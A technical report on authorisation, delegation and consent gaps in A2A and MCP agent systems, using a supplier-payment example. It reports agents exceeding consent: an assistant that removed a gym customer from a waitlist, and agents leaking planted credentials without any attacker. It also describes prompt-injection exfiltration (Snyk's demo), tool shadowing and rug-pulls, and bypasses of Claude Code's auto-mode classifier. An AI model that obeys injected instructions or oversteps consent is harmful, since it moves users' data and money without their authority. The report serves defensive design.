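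The assistant has no payment tool, so its own H contains no payments. It can pass the permission on but cannot use it. The narrowing rule therefore has to compare grants, not the abilities of the agents that pass them on.

The rule also applies to each line of delegation separately. If the assistant gives the same task to two accounts agents, both grants lie within G(1), but together the agents could pay $9,600. Some component has to count payments across the whole job. IETF's *OAuth2.0 Ext. for Multi-Agent Collab* (2026), a draft for groups of agents, sets a maximum number of accesses for the group as well as for each member. (The IETF, or Internet Engineering Task Force, publishes many of the internet's technical standards, including OAuth.)

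The rule is hard to check automatically. Software can easily compare $4,800 with $10,000, but most scopes are short labels, and each service chooses its own. One company's "standard-payments" may or may not fall within another's "supplier-transactions". Otsuka and colleagues point out that services have no shared vocabulary for such comparisons, so a server often cannot detect that a new grant is wider than the old one.

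A2A also makes permissions harder to enforce. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control*, from an open project that builds identity software for agents, explains that an A2A message has no field for the skill or operation the sender is requesting. The Agent Card can list the scopes each skill needs, but the receiving agent has to work out from free text which skill the sender wants. An MCP request names the tool, so a company can enforce a rule about the payment tool between the accounts agent and the payment server. It can't apply the same rule between the assistant and the accounts agent, because the A2A message has no field to check the rule against.

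### Asking for permission in the middle of a task

Suppose the manufacturer lets the accounts agent pay only $3,000 without further approval. The agent's limit for this task is then the smaller of $3,000 and $4,800, so it cannot pay the bill. It pauses in the "auth required" state, and the assistant passes the request up to the employee.

A2A defines this sequence but not what the answer means. The working draft of the specification, which AGNTCY quotes, explicitly leaves the scope, form, duration and revocation of the resulting permission undefined. The agent's developers, the credential's issuer or an extension to A2A must supply these details.

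If the employee approves the request, one accounts agent might treat the approval as covering only this bill, while another might treat it as permission for any payment above $3,000 for the rest of the day. Both could follow the protocol if their developers had defined the approval in those ways. Developers can even override the rule that an approval doesn't cover later messages on the same task.

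The answer may be a credential, such as a new token, and the specification recommends sending it directly to the agent that needs it over a secure channel. Sending it back through the chain of A2A messages could expose it to every agent along the way. If the parties use the chain anyway, the specification recommends binding the credential to the agent that requested it, so that no other agent can use it, and encrypting any sensitive content.

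With direct delivery, the accounts agent may resume work as soon as it receives the credential, without waiting for a message from the assistant. An assistant that isn't following the task's updates may still show the payment as paused after the money has moved.

### Identity lost over several hops

Direct delivery works only if somebody knows which agent made the request. A2A doesn't provide this information across several hops because its login works hop by hop. Lotfi and colleagues rank this gap as one of the two most severe of their 11 findings.

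In their example, a user gives a task to agent A, which delegates it to agent B, which delegates it to agent C. Agent C needs a credential for an outside service, so it pauses and sends a request back through B and A to the user. The request has no field for the original principal, the length of the chain or the agent that raised it, so to the user it appears to come from A. The service that issues the credential has no more information than the user, so it cannot make an informed decision either.

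If the credential is then passed down the chain, agent B can keep a copy and reuse it beyond the task. Binding credentials to the requesting agent, as recommended, should prevent this, but Lotfi and colleagues argue that the issuer cannot do so when the protocol never identifies that agent.

Identity can also be lost on the final connection, from the accounts agent to its payment tool. Otsuka and colleagues note that an MCP tool call contains no verifiable reference to the consent or policy decision that justified it. The payment server's log would show a valid call from the accounts agent, and an auditor would need other records to match it to the employee's request.

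Lotfi and colleagues assumed that every party follows the specification and turns on all its optional safeguards, so better compliance would not close the gap. They confirmed the gap with a formal model, not by attacking a deployed system. Their list of findings also depends partly on judgement, since their manual review rejected 4 of the 15 distinct candidates that had passed the automated checks. A company that runs every agent in a chain can add the missing identity itself, so the gap matters most when agents belong to different organisations, which is the situation A2A was designed for.

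One proposal is a signed token that identifies the original principal and each agent in the chain. A request for authorisation would have to include this record, so an employee could see, for example, that an accounts agent had raised it. The resulting credential would work only at the intended service and only for the agent that holds a particular cryptographic key. The proposal would make these requirements part of the protocol because a single participant that ignores them can break the chain.

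### Permissions that grow during a task

Lotfi and colleagues list scope amplification, their term for growing scope, as a separate finding and classify it as an elevation of privilege. It also arises when a task pauses for authorisation. An A2A task can pause any number of times, and they describe this loop as central to how credentials accumulate in long chains.

For example, the accounts agent might pause to get permission to pay a supplier $4,800, then pause again to get permission to update the supplier's out-of-date bank details. Each request is reasonable by itself. But an agent with both permissions can change the supplier's account number and then send money to the new account, which many companies would never let one employee do alone.

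The task's permission covered one payment, not changes to supplier records. Under the narrowing rule, the second request was therefore for new authority, and someone entitled to change those records should have decided whether to grant it. A2A has no field for the original limit, so the software cannot check a later request against it unless the developers store the limit themselves.

A company could avoid repeated pauses by getting every permission at the start. *OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows* (Jia and Peng, 2026) proposes that an agent collect the scopes for a whole workflow and ask for them once. The user would see fewer requests. But unless the system adds other restrictions, the agent would already hold the permissions for the last step while it was reading web pages in the first step.

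*Proposal for Improving Google A2A Protocol* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) suggests a narrower kind of combined approval. In its example, an agent books a holiday and asks the user to approve three payments together: $1,000 for a hotel, $500 for a flight and $50 for a taxi. The resulting token covers only those payments. This works if the agent knows the full list in advance, which isn't always possible for tasks such as finding and fixing a fault.

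### When the task ends

The tokens that agents obtain for an A2A task may remain valid after the task ends. The authorization server that issued them may have no record of the task. AGNTCY notes that A2A has no standard way to bind a credential to a task's identifier or make the two expire together. If the employee cancels the payment at 10:05 but the accounts agent's token is valid until 11:00, the payment server has no basis for refusing a payment at 10:30.

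Token exchange makes this harder to control because it creates additional tokens. Under the standard, exchanging a token normally leaves the old one valid and creates no close link between the two. Revoking the employee's original token therefore doesn't necessarily revoke the one held by the accounts agent. A revocation can be passed on, but Jones and colleagues leave that to each implementation. An authorization server can also issue a refresh token, which lets an agent get new access tokens after the original credential has expired. This is useful for overnight jobs, but it deliberately extends access beyond the user's session.

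Short lifetimes limit the damage that misused tokens can cause. Louck and colleagues describe a booking agent whose payment token stays valid for hours or days, long enough for the agent to make extra payments by accident or on purpose. For sensitive operations, they propose lifetimes of 30 seconds to five minutes, with tokens that expire after one use or a set time. King and colleagues suggest that services allow for clock differences of about five minutes when they check expiry, so a service following both proposals could accept a five-minute token about ten minutes after it was issued.

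Software can make many payments in even five minutes, so a token with a short lifetime also needs limits on the amount and the number of uses. The payment server has to enforce the limit on uses itself by keeping a record of the tokens it has already accepted.

Revoking a permission stops an agent immediately only if the receiving service checks whether the permission is still valid. In *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski (2026) propose credentials that cover a single task, with a shared registry of revocations. Once an agent's identity is revoked, the system stops renewing its certificate, and its later attempts to connect fail. But Budzyn and colleagues acknowledge that this takes effect immediately only if the other party looks up the agent in the registry when checking its certificate.

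Such lookups take time, so services often store the answers. King and colleagues suggest refreshing the stored answers every few minutes when the stakes are high and every hour when they are lower. With hourly refreshes, a service could accept a token for almost an hour after it is revoked. Each service also needs a rule for when the registry is unavailable. Rejecting every request stops legitimate work, while accepting them all gives an attacker a reason to take the registry offline.

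A connection that is already open may bypass the check. Louck and colleagues cite a flaw in GitLab, a code-hosting service, that let long-lived connections keep accepting revoked tokens. Lotfi and colleagues list a similar weakness in A2A, where a stream of task updates can leak information after a revocation. They also found that A2A sets no time limit on a paused task, so an employee could approve a payment days after the request, when the invoice may have changed or already been paid.

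### Repairs in use and in draft

Some repairs are ready to use, but those that would cover a whole chain across several companies mostly exist as proposals.

| Repair | Effect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | Replaces a token with one for the next service | Published standard, but narrowing is optional |
| Binding to a recipient | Makes a token valid only at a named service | Published standard |
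| Binding to a sender | Makes a token useless without the holder's private key | Published standards |
| Rules for individual tools | Limit which tools an agent can call | Available in products |
| Credentials requested in mid-task | Give the request and answer a fixed format | Experimental A2A extension |
| Tokens bound to one task | Limit the action, the resource and the time | Proposed |
| Verifiable delegation chains across companies | Identify the principal and every agent involved | Drafts |

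If the accounts agent's token is bound to its recipient, the payment server, nobody can use it to read invoices, but a thief could still use it at the payment server. Binding the token to its sender as well prevents this. The agent must then sign each request with its private key, and the server rejects the token without a matching signature. Neither measure helps if an attacker controls the accounts agent itself, because the agent can sign whatever it sends.

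Task-based access control limits an agent's permissions to what its current task requires. AGNTCY has released software that does part of this. Administrators name the tools an agent may call and can require a person's approval for some of them. The software checks these rules at every call, so a change takes effect immediately instead of when the next token is issued. The manufacturer could use these rules to require approval whenever the accounts agent calls its payment tool.

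However, the rule would apply to every job the accounts agent does. AGNTCY calls this standing authority and distinguishes it from authority for a single task, which its software doesn't yet issue. It lists three missing pieces:

- An A2A extension would let the sender name the operation it is requesting. The receiver could use this only to narrow the sender's permissions, because otherwise a sender could gain rights simply by claiming them.
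- A connection between the approval system and A2A would put the task into the "auth required" state when a tool call needs approval.
- A common format for the resulting permission would specify the agent, the task, the action, the resource and the expiry time, along with rules for checking them.

Other developers have worked on the pause itself. MuleSoft's *A2A In-Task Authorization Code Policy* documents a gateway feature that requests additional credentials through OAuth. The feature supports A2A version 0.3.0 but not 1.0. DSR Corporation's *OID4VC in Agent2Agent protocol* describes an extension that lets an agent request verifiable credentials, which are statements signed by an issuer the recipient trusts. The code is in the A2A project's repositories, where a2aproject's *OID4VP In-Task Authorization Extension* (2026) is marked experimental.

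The published standard and the newer proposals differ on whether services may use a signed delegation chain to decide on access. Jones and colleagues allow a token from an exchange to list every earlier actor, but services must base access decisions only on the current actor and the token's main fields. King and colleagues want services to enforce rules about the whole path, such as refusing a request from a particular user if it came through a particular agent. A company that uses standard token exchange therefore gets a record for its auditors, but it needs additional rules before the payment server can reject a payment because of an agent earlier in the chain.

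King and colleagues also want a gateway to preserve the record when it translates a request from one protocol to another. The gateway would check the chain, exchange the token for one that the other company accepts and log the decision. Their document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper valid for at most six months unless updated. Its stated expiry date was 16 September 2026.

Several other drafts cover parts of the same problem. IETF's *AAuth-Protocol* (2026) starts from the fact that OAuth clients have no identity of their own, only identifiers issued separately by each authorization server. IETF's *AAP* (2026) combines short-lived permissions with signed statements of delegation, and would pass revocations between organisations within a fixed time. Having competing drafts is a problem because a delegation chain that crosses companies works only if every company uses the same format.

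The OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, has worked on two related methods. One is a form of token exchange that names the user and the agent separately. The other, called CIBA, sends an approval request to the user's phone or another registered device, so the user doesn't have to be logged in when the agent needs an answer. Otsuka and colleagues argue that CIBA cannot keep up with the number of actions that autonomous agents take. This is a serious objection to using CIBA for every tool call, but a weaker one to using it for occasional large payments, where a company may want the delay.

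The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on agent identity in February 2026. It covers authentication, authorisation, governance, proof of who did what and controls on prompt injection. NIST also started a separate initiative that month to develop standards for agents. Otsuka and colleagues reviewed this work in April and found no implementation guidance in the concept paper and no production-ready standard for tracing a chain of agents back to a person.

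Methods for identifying the programs themselves are more developed. SPIFFE, a standard for giving running programs short-lived certificates, is in production use, and Otsuka and colleagues report that the payments company Block combines it with OAuth for its agents. The security analysis section in AIMS, a related IETF draft for agents, was still only a placeholder.

### A valid chain and an unwanted payment

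Even a complete chain with valid signatures would show only that each party had permission to pass on the task. Suppose the supplier's web page contains a false account number, and the assistant copies it into the request for a payment token. The authorization server issues a token for one payment of $4,800 to that account. The employee asked the assistant to pay the bill, the assistant delegated the payment, and the amount is within every limit, so the payment server sends the money to the wrong account, which is the only one the token allows.

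Otsuka and colleagues describe this as the difference between authenticating the container, such as a token or certificate, and authenticating the content, such as the intent behind a tool call. AGNTCY's design has a similar limit. The employee's objective is written in ordinary prose, so a person can consider it when approving a request, but the payment server cannot check a tool call against it.

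The manufacturer can still keep the false account number out of the token by having the authorization server take the number from the company's own supplier records instead of from the assistant's request. The web page could still influence when the assistant asks for a payment or which bill it chooses, and no signature on the chain would reveal that.

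## How tools that are safe alone become unsafe together

A host that connects to several tool servers can combine their capabilities. The purchasing assistant's web-reading server can fetch any public page but can't access the manufacturer's records, while its invoice server has the records but no connection to the outside world. Neither server could leak an invoice amount by itself. But the assistant can use both, so it could read an invoice and then put the amount into its next web request, where the website's owner would see it.

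If P₁ to Pₙ are the sets of actions that the servers allow, the host can do everything in their union:

P₁ ∪ P₂ ∪ … ∪ Pₙ

A host can do more than everything its tools can do separately, because the model can also copy one tool's output into another tool's input. An agent's combined authority is everything it can do by using its tools in any order and passing data between them.

A check inside one server covers only that server's part of the path. The invoice server can verify the assistant's token and scope, but it has no information about where the invoice goes next. The web-reading server can reject a malformed address, but it cannot detect that a valid address contains data from an invoice. Reviewing the servers' code doesn't help much either. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026), a study of MCP tools, points out that the model or the user chooses the sequence of tools at run time, so the link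 between two tools appears in neither tool's source code.

### The Snyk Labs demonstration

*Prompt Injection Meets MCP* (2025), by the security company Snyk, describes how its researchers led an agent along such a path. They built the agent with LibreChat, an open-source chat application, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, and connected it to two tool servers. One was Anthropic's official server for fetching web pages, and the other was a community project that converts web pages and local files to Markdown, a simple text format.

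The user asked the agent to fetch a web page that the researchers controlled, which contained an instruction hidden from human viewers. The web-fetching server returned the page's text, including the hidden instruction. The host added the text to the model's context, and the model followed the instruction. The agent used the Markdown server to read a file on the machine where that server ran, then used the web-fetching server again to send the file's contents to an address the researchers controlled. The host never asked the user for approval.

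This was a staged test with no victims. It used GPT-4o mini, a small model, so it is weak evidence of how often a current model would follow such an instruction.

The Markdown server was flawed on its own, because it would convert any file its process could read. Snyk reported this and a second flaw to the maintainer on 6 May 2025, and the maintainer accepted the fixes Snyk supplied the next day. Snyk's advisory, *Files or Directories Accessible to External Parties Affecting mcp-markdownify-server package* (2025), describes the file-reading fix as present in the source code but not yet published, so people who installed the packaged version may have stayed exposed for longer.

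In *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) nevertheless treat the case as a failure of composition, and the flaw doesn't undermine their argument. Even if the repaired server could read only one project folder, the agent could still send out a file from that folder by the same route. The repair limits the damage, but it doesn't stop a web page from starting the sequence.

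Zheng and colleagues identify four controls that failed together:

- Content separation would have prevented text on the page from triggering tool calls. Trust labels are one way to do this.
- A limit on combined authority would have stopped the agent from reading local files and sending data out in a session that already contained an outsider's text.
- Specific consent would have required a separate question about the local file and another about the outgoing data. The user had agreed only to fetching a page.
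- A joined record would have listed the page and the calls that followed it in order. Each server's own log would have shown only ordinary calls.

Any of the first three could have prevented the leak, while the record would only have helped someone discover it afterwards. Consent also depends on what the host shows the user. In another Snyk demonstration, the host asked the user to approve an altered command, but the request looked like the one the user expected, and the researchers thought most people would click "yes".

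### Leaks without an attacker

An agent can also combine tools unsafely without any hidden instruction. In *MCPHunt*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave agents routine tasks and access to eight MCP servers, none of them malicious. They planted fake credentials in places such as files and databases, then searched the agents' later tool calls for the same strings.

Some tasks required the agent to copy everything, including the credentials. Li and colleagues therefore focused on tasks such as writing a summary or a script, where the agent could have left the credentials out. The five models still carried credentials across a boundary, or triggered a related warning, in 11.5% to 41.3% of these runs.

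The risk depended heavily on the route. For GPT-5.4, the rate ranged from 0% to 74.4% depending on the kind of route, and the problem was concentrated in tasks that moved data out of a browser. The kind of route accounted for about 62% of the explainable variation, and the choice of model for about 32%. A company may therefore gain more by removing a risky route than by switching models, but the tasks were artificial and the researchers have not yet checked them against records from real businesses.

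### Counting the combinations

Twenty tools need 20 separate checks. But a reviewer who also wants to check what happens when the output of one tool feeds another has to consider

20 × 19 = 380

ordered pairs. The order matters because reading a file and then sending a message can leak the file, while sending the message first usually cannot. Chains of three different tools add 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possibilities. Even that count leaves out the chain in the Snyk demonstration, which used the same web tool at the beginning and the end. If tools can repeat, there are 20³ = 8,000 chains of three calls.

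*Agent Smith in Action* covers 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools, or about nine per server, so an agent could reach 20 tools with only two or three servers. Adding a twenty-first tool means checking one more tool on its own, but 40 more ordered pairs.

Invariant Labs (2025), Snyk's research division, argues that a security review has to consider every possible set of tools, because an agent may combine any of them. For 20 tools, that is 2²⁰, or more than a million sets. Most are harmless, but there are too many to review one by one.

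Toxic flow analysis, a method from Invariant Labs, makes the problem manageable by labelling individual tools instead. The software records how trustworthy each tool's output is, how sensitive its data are and whether it can send data out, so 20 tools need 60 labels. It then builds a graph of possible tool sequences and searches for dangerous paths. The results are only as accurate as the labels, and somebody has to repeat the analysis whenever a server adds or changes a tool.

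### Three properties in one session

Willison (2025) gives a simpler warning sign in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. An agent is open to data theft if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An outsider can use the untrusted content to make the agent read the private data and send it out. Willison says users can easily create this combination by accident with MCP, because it encourages them to mix tools from different sources.

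Here is how the purchasing assistant's connections compare:

| Connection | Untrusted content | Private data | Outward channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web-reading server | Yes | No | Yes, through the addresses it requests |
| Invoice server | Yes, if suppliers wrote text that nobody has checked | Yes | No |
| Accounts agent | Yes, in its replies | Possibly | Yes |

The first two rows already contain all three properties, although both servers are read-only. A tool that only reads web pages still sends a request to somebody else's computer, and that request can contain data.

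MCP gives developers a limited way to describe such differences. A server can attach hints to a tool indicating whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe and whether it interacts with the outside world. In a March post, Model Context Protocol (2026) stresses that a host must treat these hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Each hint also describes only its own tool, not the others in the session. In the post's example, the risk of a tool that searches email depends on what else the agent can do.

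Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the warning sign into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes something or communicates externally.

If a task needs all three properties and the agent cannot restart with an empty context, a person or another reliable check must supervise the agent. The third property is broader than Willison's version because it includes actions such as deleting a file or paying a bill.

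### The cost of forbidding the combination

The purchasing assistant could comply by giving up any one property. Without access to untrusted content, it could read only pages from vetted authors, so it couldn't look for new suppliers. Without access to private data or sensitive systems, it couldn't match a bill to an invoice. If it kept both kinds of access but couldn't act, it could prepare a payment for an employee to approve, which would remove much of the benefit of automation.

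Meta allows an agent to change its configuration during a session. The assistant could browse suppliers' sites first, then permanently disable outside communication before opening any invoices. This would work for a report on supplier prices, but not for a job where the assistant has to contact a supplier after checking the records. Meta also acknowledges that the rule doesn't suit background jobs well, because asking a person may be disruptive or ineffective.

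In a later addition to *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison objected to one of the permitted pairs, arguing that an agent with untrusted input and the ability to change things can cause harm even without private data. Meta's rule covers sensitive systems as well as private data, so it would still apply to a payment tool. But the objection holds for systems that nobody thought to classify as sensitive, such as a shared calendar or a public forum.

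The ability to send data out is usually the easiest property to remove. In June 2026, Willison praised OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, an optional setting that restricts outgoing network requests with fixed rules instead of a model's judgement. Hidden instructions can still distort an answer, but they have fewer ways to send data out. OpenAI's security chief described the mode as a setting for people at higher risk, because it reduces what the product can do.

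It is hard to list every outward channel, however. Anthropic limited Claude's web-fetching tool mainly to addresses the user had entered or a search had returned, but the tool could also open links on pages it had already fetched. The researcher Ayush Paul used this exception to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then removed the exception.

### Gaps in tool authorization

The three-part test treats a tool as either present or absent. In practice, an agent's power also depends on how precisely a server controls access to its tools. Besides the missing link between a tool call and the consent behind it, Otsuka and colleagues list five gaps in MCP:

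- An agent that has logged in to a server can use all its tools, with no separate credential check for each one.
- The tools share the server's permissions, so a call with harmless-looking input can lead to a sensitive action. This is a form of the confused deputy problem.
- An attacker who takes over a server gets the permissions of all its tools at once.
- Records are scattered across the logs of individual tools, with no single trail from the user's request to the resulting calls.
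- The agent receives descriptions of tools it doesn't need, which gives injected instructions more to aim at.

Some of these are common defaults that developers can change. A server can require a different scope for each tool, and a gateway can filter the list of tools before it reaches the agent. Otsuka and colleagues wrote in April 2026, before the July revision of MCP put the tool's name in a request header. The header makes rules for individual tools easier to enforce, but it doesn't connect a call to the user's consent.

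Reducing one gap can make another worse. If the manufacturer splits its invoice tools between two servers, an attacker who takes over one server gets fewer permissions. But the records are then in more places, and a host connected to both servers has the same combined authority as before.

### Approved tools that change

All these reviews assume that a tool stays the same after someone approves it. But the host requests tool descriptions from the server, so the server's operator can change them after the user approves the tool. An April 2025 post on Willison's blog describes a tool that looks safe on the first day and is redirecting the user's keys to an attacker by the seventh.

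The same post describes tool shadowing, in which a malicious server interferes with calls to a trusted one. Both servers' tool descriptions are in the same context, so text in one description can affect how the model uses the other server's tools, even if the servers never exchange data. A user might therefore review the trusted server thoroughly and still get a harmful call to it because of a server added later.

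A host can store a fingerprint of each approved tool description and its argument format, and ask for approval again if either changes. This catches changes to the text but not to the program behind it. The operator of a remote invoice server could start copying every request to another company without changing the description. The host can also fix the exact software version if the server runs on the user's own machine, but with a remote server the user has to rely on the operator.

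### Skills that nobody has verified

The problem is harder with A2A, where a client judges a remote agent mainly by the skills listed on its Agent Card. Lotfi and colleagues found that each skill consists only of an identifier, a name, a description and tags, all written by the agent's operator. These claims are unverified even when the card is signed.

In a review of combined authority, omissions from an agent's card matter as much as false claims. The accounts agent's card might truthfully list "pays supplier invoices" as a skill but omit the agent's ability to search the web and send email. The manufacturer then couldn't tell whether delegating a task would bring all three dangerous properties together. Without other evidence, such as a contract or an audit, the cautious assumption is that a remote agent has all three.

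Lotfi and colleagues propose a signed third-party statement that would link a skill to a particular agent, a signing key and a validity period. The client would have to get the third party's key from a source it already trusts, because a dishonest agent could otherwise put the address of a false key on its own card.

Lotfi and colleagues tested the proposal in a formal model. They found a counterexample even with A2A's existing protections, including signed cards, and adding the statement removed it. But a true statement about one skill would not rule out other tools.

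### Isolation

Snyk recommends treating tool servers as untrusted third-party code and running them in a container, which separates a program from the rest of the machine. In the demonstration, a container around the Markdown server would have kept most of the computer's files out of reach. The server could still have read any folder the user had shared with the container, and the web server could still have sent the contents out.

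Sophos, another security company, notes that such protection is often optional. It cites OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can run each session's tool calls in a separate container. OpenClaw's documentation describes this as an imperfect boundary that still limits the damage.

A container separates a server from the machine, but the results from different servers still end up together in the model's context. To keep them apart, the manufacturer could run one session for suppliers' pages and another for invoices. The first session would have no invoices to leak, and the second would contain no instructions from the web. This works only if the sessions exchange nothing but values in a strict format, such as a price, because a free-text summary could carry an instruction from the first session to the second.

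### Permissions for individual tools

Turning off unneeded tools limits what an agent can do and reduces the work of reviewing it. An agent with five tools has 20 ordered pairs of tools to review, compared with 380 for an agent with 20 tools. GitHub offers a read-only mode for its tool server, but only about 17% of users turn it on, according to the March post on MCP's tool hints.

Permissions work best when they match the task. Summarising a web page doesn't require access to local files, so a host that enabled only the web tool for that request would have stopped Snyk's test at the second call. But many useful tasks need tools that are risky together. The purchasing assistant has to read both a supplier's page and an invoice to check a price, and a list of allowed tools cannot express a rule such as "no web requests after opening an invoice".

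### Gateways that check each call

A gateway can enforce that kind of rule if it keeps a record of the session. In a basic version, it notes whether the agent has received untrusted content and whether it has read private data. Once both have happened, the gateway blocks any call that could send data out, or asks a person. Applied to the Snyk demonstration, the rule works like this:

| Call | Untrusted content already received | Private data already read | Decision |
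|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the web page | No | No | Allow |
| Read the local file | Yes | No | Allow |
| Send the contents out | Yes | Yes | Block or ask |

The first and last calls use the same tool, so a rule for that tool alone would have to allow both or block both. The gateway can tell them apart by what happened between them.

The same rule would also interrupt legitimate work. If the purchasing assistant reads a supplier's page, then an invoice, and then tries to open a second supplier's page, the gateway detects the same pattern and blocks the request. The rule also misses some failures. In the tests by Li and colleagues, no outsider had supplied malicious content, so a gateway that acted only after untrusted text had been read could let the credentials through. The rule also doesn't stop harm that requires no private data. An assistant that had read a false account number on a web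 page but had not yet opened an invoice could still send that number to the accounts agent.

A more precise gateway would also compare each call with the task. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) proposes authorising every call under the policy that applies at that point in the chain. For a routine job, the manufacturer could write the policy in advance. The policy for paying a bill might let the agent look up one invoice, read pages from that supplier's site and send a single message to the accounts agent, with the account number taken from the company's own records.

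Open-ended requests are harder because someone or something has to decide whether an unexpected call serves the user's purpose. A second model can make that judgement, but it can make mistakes. Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code, its coding agent, decides whether to let an action go ahead without asking the user. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, using versions available in July 2026, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in this mode. The following month, according to *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), the security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack that he says works 80% of the time. Both results can be true, because the test's 72 scenarios could not include every method an attacker might try.

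In its guidance for companies, OpenAI says that authorisation and policy controls must still work when an agent is mistaken or misaligned. This is a reason to use fixed rules for the most damaging actions, with a model's judgement as an additional check. For example, a fixed payment limit still applies when both the assistant and the model checking it have misread a page.

A gateway's record is complete only if every call goes through it. Many hosts have built-in tools, such as a command line, that don't use MCP. The March post on MCP's tool hints warns that a single injected instruction could make an agent with unrestricted command-line access leak data, wherever the tool came from. The manufacturer would have to send calls to built-in tools through the gateway too, or block the agent's network access another way.

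Delegation creates a similar gap. When the assistant sends a task to the accounts agent, the assistant's gateway can check the A2A message but not the tool calls the accounts agent then makes. If the manufacturer runs both agents, it can place a second gateway in front of the payment server and pass the session's history along with the task. If another company runs the accounts agent, the manufacturer can't check anything after the outgoing message.

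## Who asks for consent, keeps the record and enforces the rules

The manufacturer may require an employee to approve the $4,800 payment, but the accounts agent has no direct contact with the employee. The agent sends its approval request to the assistant, whose host controls what appears on the employee's screen. The payment server moves the money, but it normally receives neither the approval request nor the employee's response.

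### What the employee approves

Suppose the host displays "Approve payment of this month's supplier bill?" and the employee clicks "yes". The assistant's model wrote that question to summarise the accounts agent's request. The request contains an amount, a payee and an account number, none of which the employee saw. Many payments would fit the same summary, including one to a false account number from a web page.

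Approving a tool covers even more. If the employee approves a question about a due date and tells the host to stop asking about messages to the accounts agent, the host can also send that agent a payment order without asking.

Approval for a whole session comes too early, because the employee cannot take account of a web page the assistant hasn't read yet. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes a similar problem with permissions that a system checks only at start-up. In its example, an attacker takes over a scheduling component, and the agent still relies on the start-up decisions when it calls sensitive account tools. The guidance recommends checking permission at every call.

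A user who asks for a result hasn't consented to every way of achieving it. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), an AI assistant in Australia booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user wanted the classes but had not approved those steps, and the agent couldn't undo the removal.

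Delegation makes consent harder to judge, because an agent's instruction can look like a person's. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this problem in auto mode, where a second model, called a classifier, decides which actions to allow. When Claude Code passes work to a subagent, the main agent's instruction appears where the user's message would be, so every task looks authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier before the handover, when it can still compare the task with the user's words. The classifier runs again when the subagent returns its results, but this second check can only add a warning.

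Anthropic controls both sides of this handover. If another company ran the accounts agent, that company would have only the assistant's version of what the employee wanted.

The classifier also makes mistakes about consent. In a test on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far, it missed about nine (17%). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly treated an earlier request or approval as permission.

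### Approving without reading

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they consider some questions, although they may reject a plan because it is poor rather than unsafe.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. In 110 cases, neither the tester nor auto mode stopped the command.

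Anthropic used these results to justify a change to its own product. The testers also weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than an employee approving a real payment. But the stakes were just as low at the start of a session, so low stakes don't easily explain why testers became less careful later.

Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Asking for permission at every hop could therefore reduce security, because the employee may have stopped reading the requests by the time an important one arrives. Fixed rules can handle routine calls, so the employee only has to answer a few questions about payments. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems.

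### One approval for one payment

NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, recommends signing sensitive MCP messages and binding each request to its time and context. It also recommends expiry times and protection against replay, which means using a valid message a second time. The manufacturer could apply the same techniques to approvals:

1. The accounts agent prepares a record of the exact payment, with the payee, account number, amount and invoice number. The record also has an expiry time and a unique number.
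2. An approval program displays these fields to the employee directly, without a summary from a language model.
3. If the employee agrees, the program computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the record and signs it with a key that no agent holds.
4. The payment server computes the fingerprint of the payment it has received. It pays only if the fingerprints match, the signature is valid, the approval hasn't expired and the unique number is new.

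If p is the payment that the employee approved, p′ is the payment that the server received and H is the fingerprint function, the server requires

H(p′) = H(p)

Changing the amount to $4,900 or even one digit of the account number would produce a different fingerprint, and the server would refuse the payment.

The approval's unique number also prevents accidental double payments. Under the July revision of MCP, if a connection breaks during a call, the client has to send the call again with a new request identifier. The payment server might already have paid, and the NSA notes that MCP itself doesn't prevent a repeated operation from taking effect again. The approval's number stays the same, so the server can recognise the second request as a repeat.

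When a task pauses for approval, a server can give the client a state object to return with the answer, so that the server doesn't have to store the task's state itself. Akamai, a network and security company, warns that the client then controls the state, so the server must check that nobody has changed it.

None of this guarantees that the account number is correct. An employee may approve a number they don't recognize, especially if the rest of the bill looks right, so the manufacturer still has to check the number against its supplier records.

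### Logs that look normal separately

Suppose the false account number goes undetected and the money goes to the wrong account. The web-reading server logged a request for a public page, and the invoice server logged an authorised client reading an invoice. The accounts agent recorded a task from a known colleague, and the payment server recorded a payment below its limit. An auditor could check each log separately and find nothing wrong.

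The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance describes a similar case, in which several agents wrongly approve a payment or update a record. Each agent makes only part of the decision, and the fragmented logs make it hard to tell which component caused the error.

A joined record would bring together five items:

| Item | Entry for this payment | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The manufacturer, represented by the employee | The assistant's host |
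| Delegations | Employee to assistant, then assistant to accounts agent, with the limits on each | The authorization server, if the agents exchanged tokens |
| Source of content | Account number from the supplier's web page | The assistant's host, if it tracked provenance |
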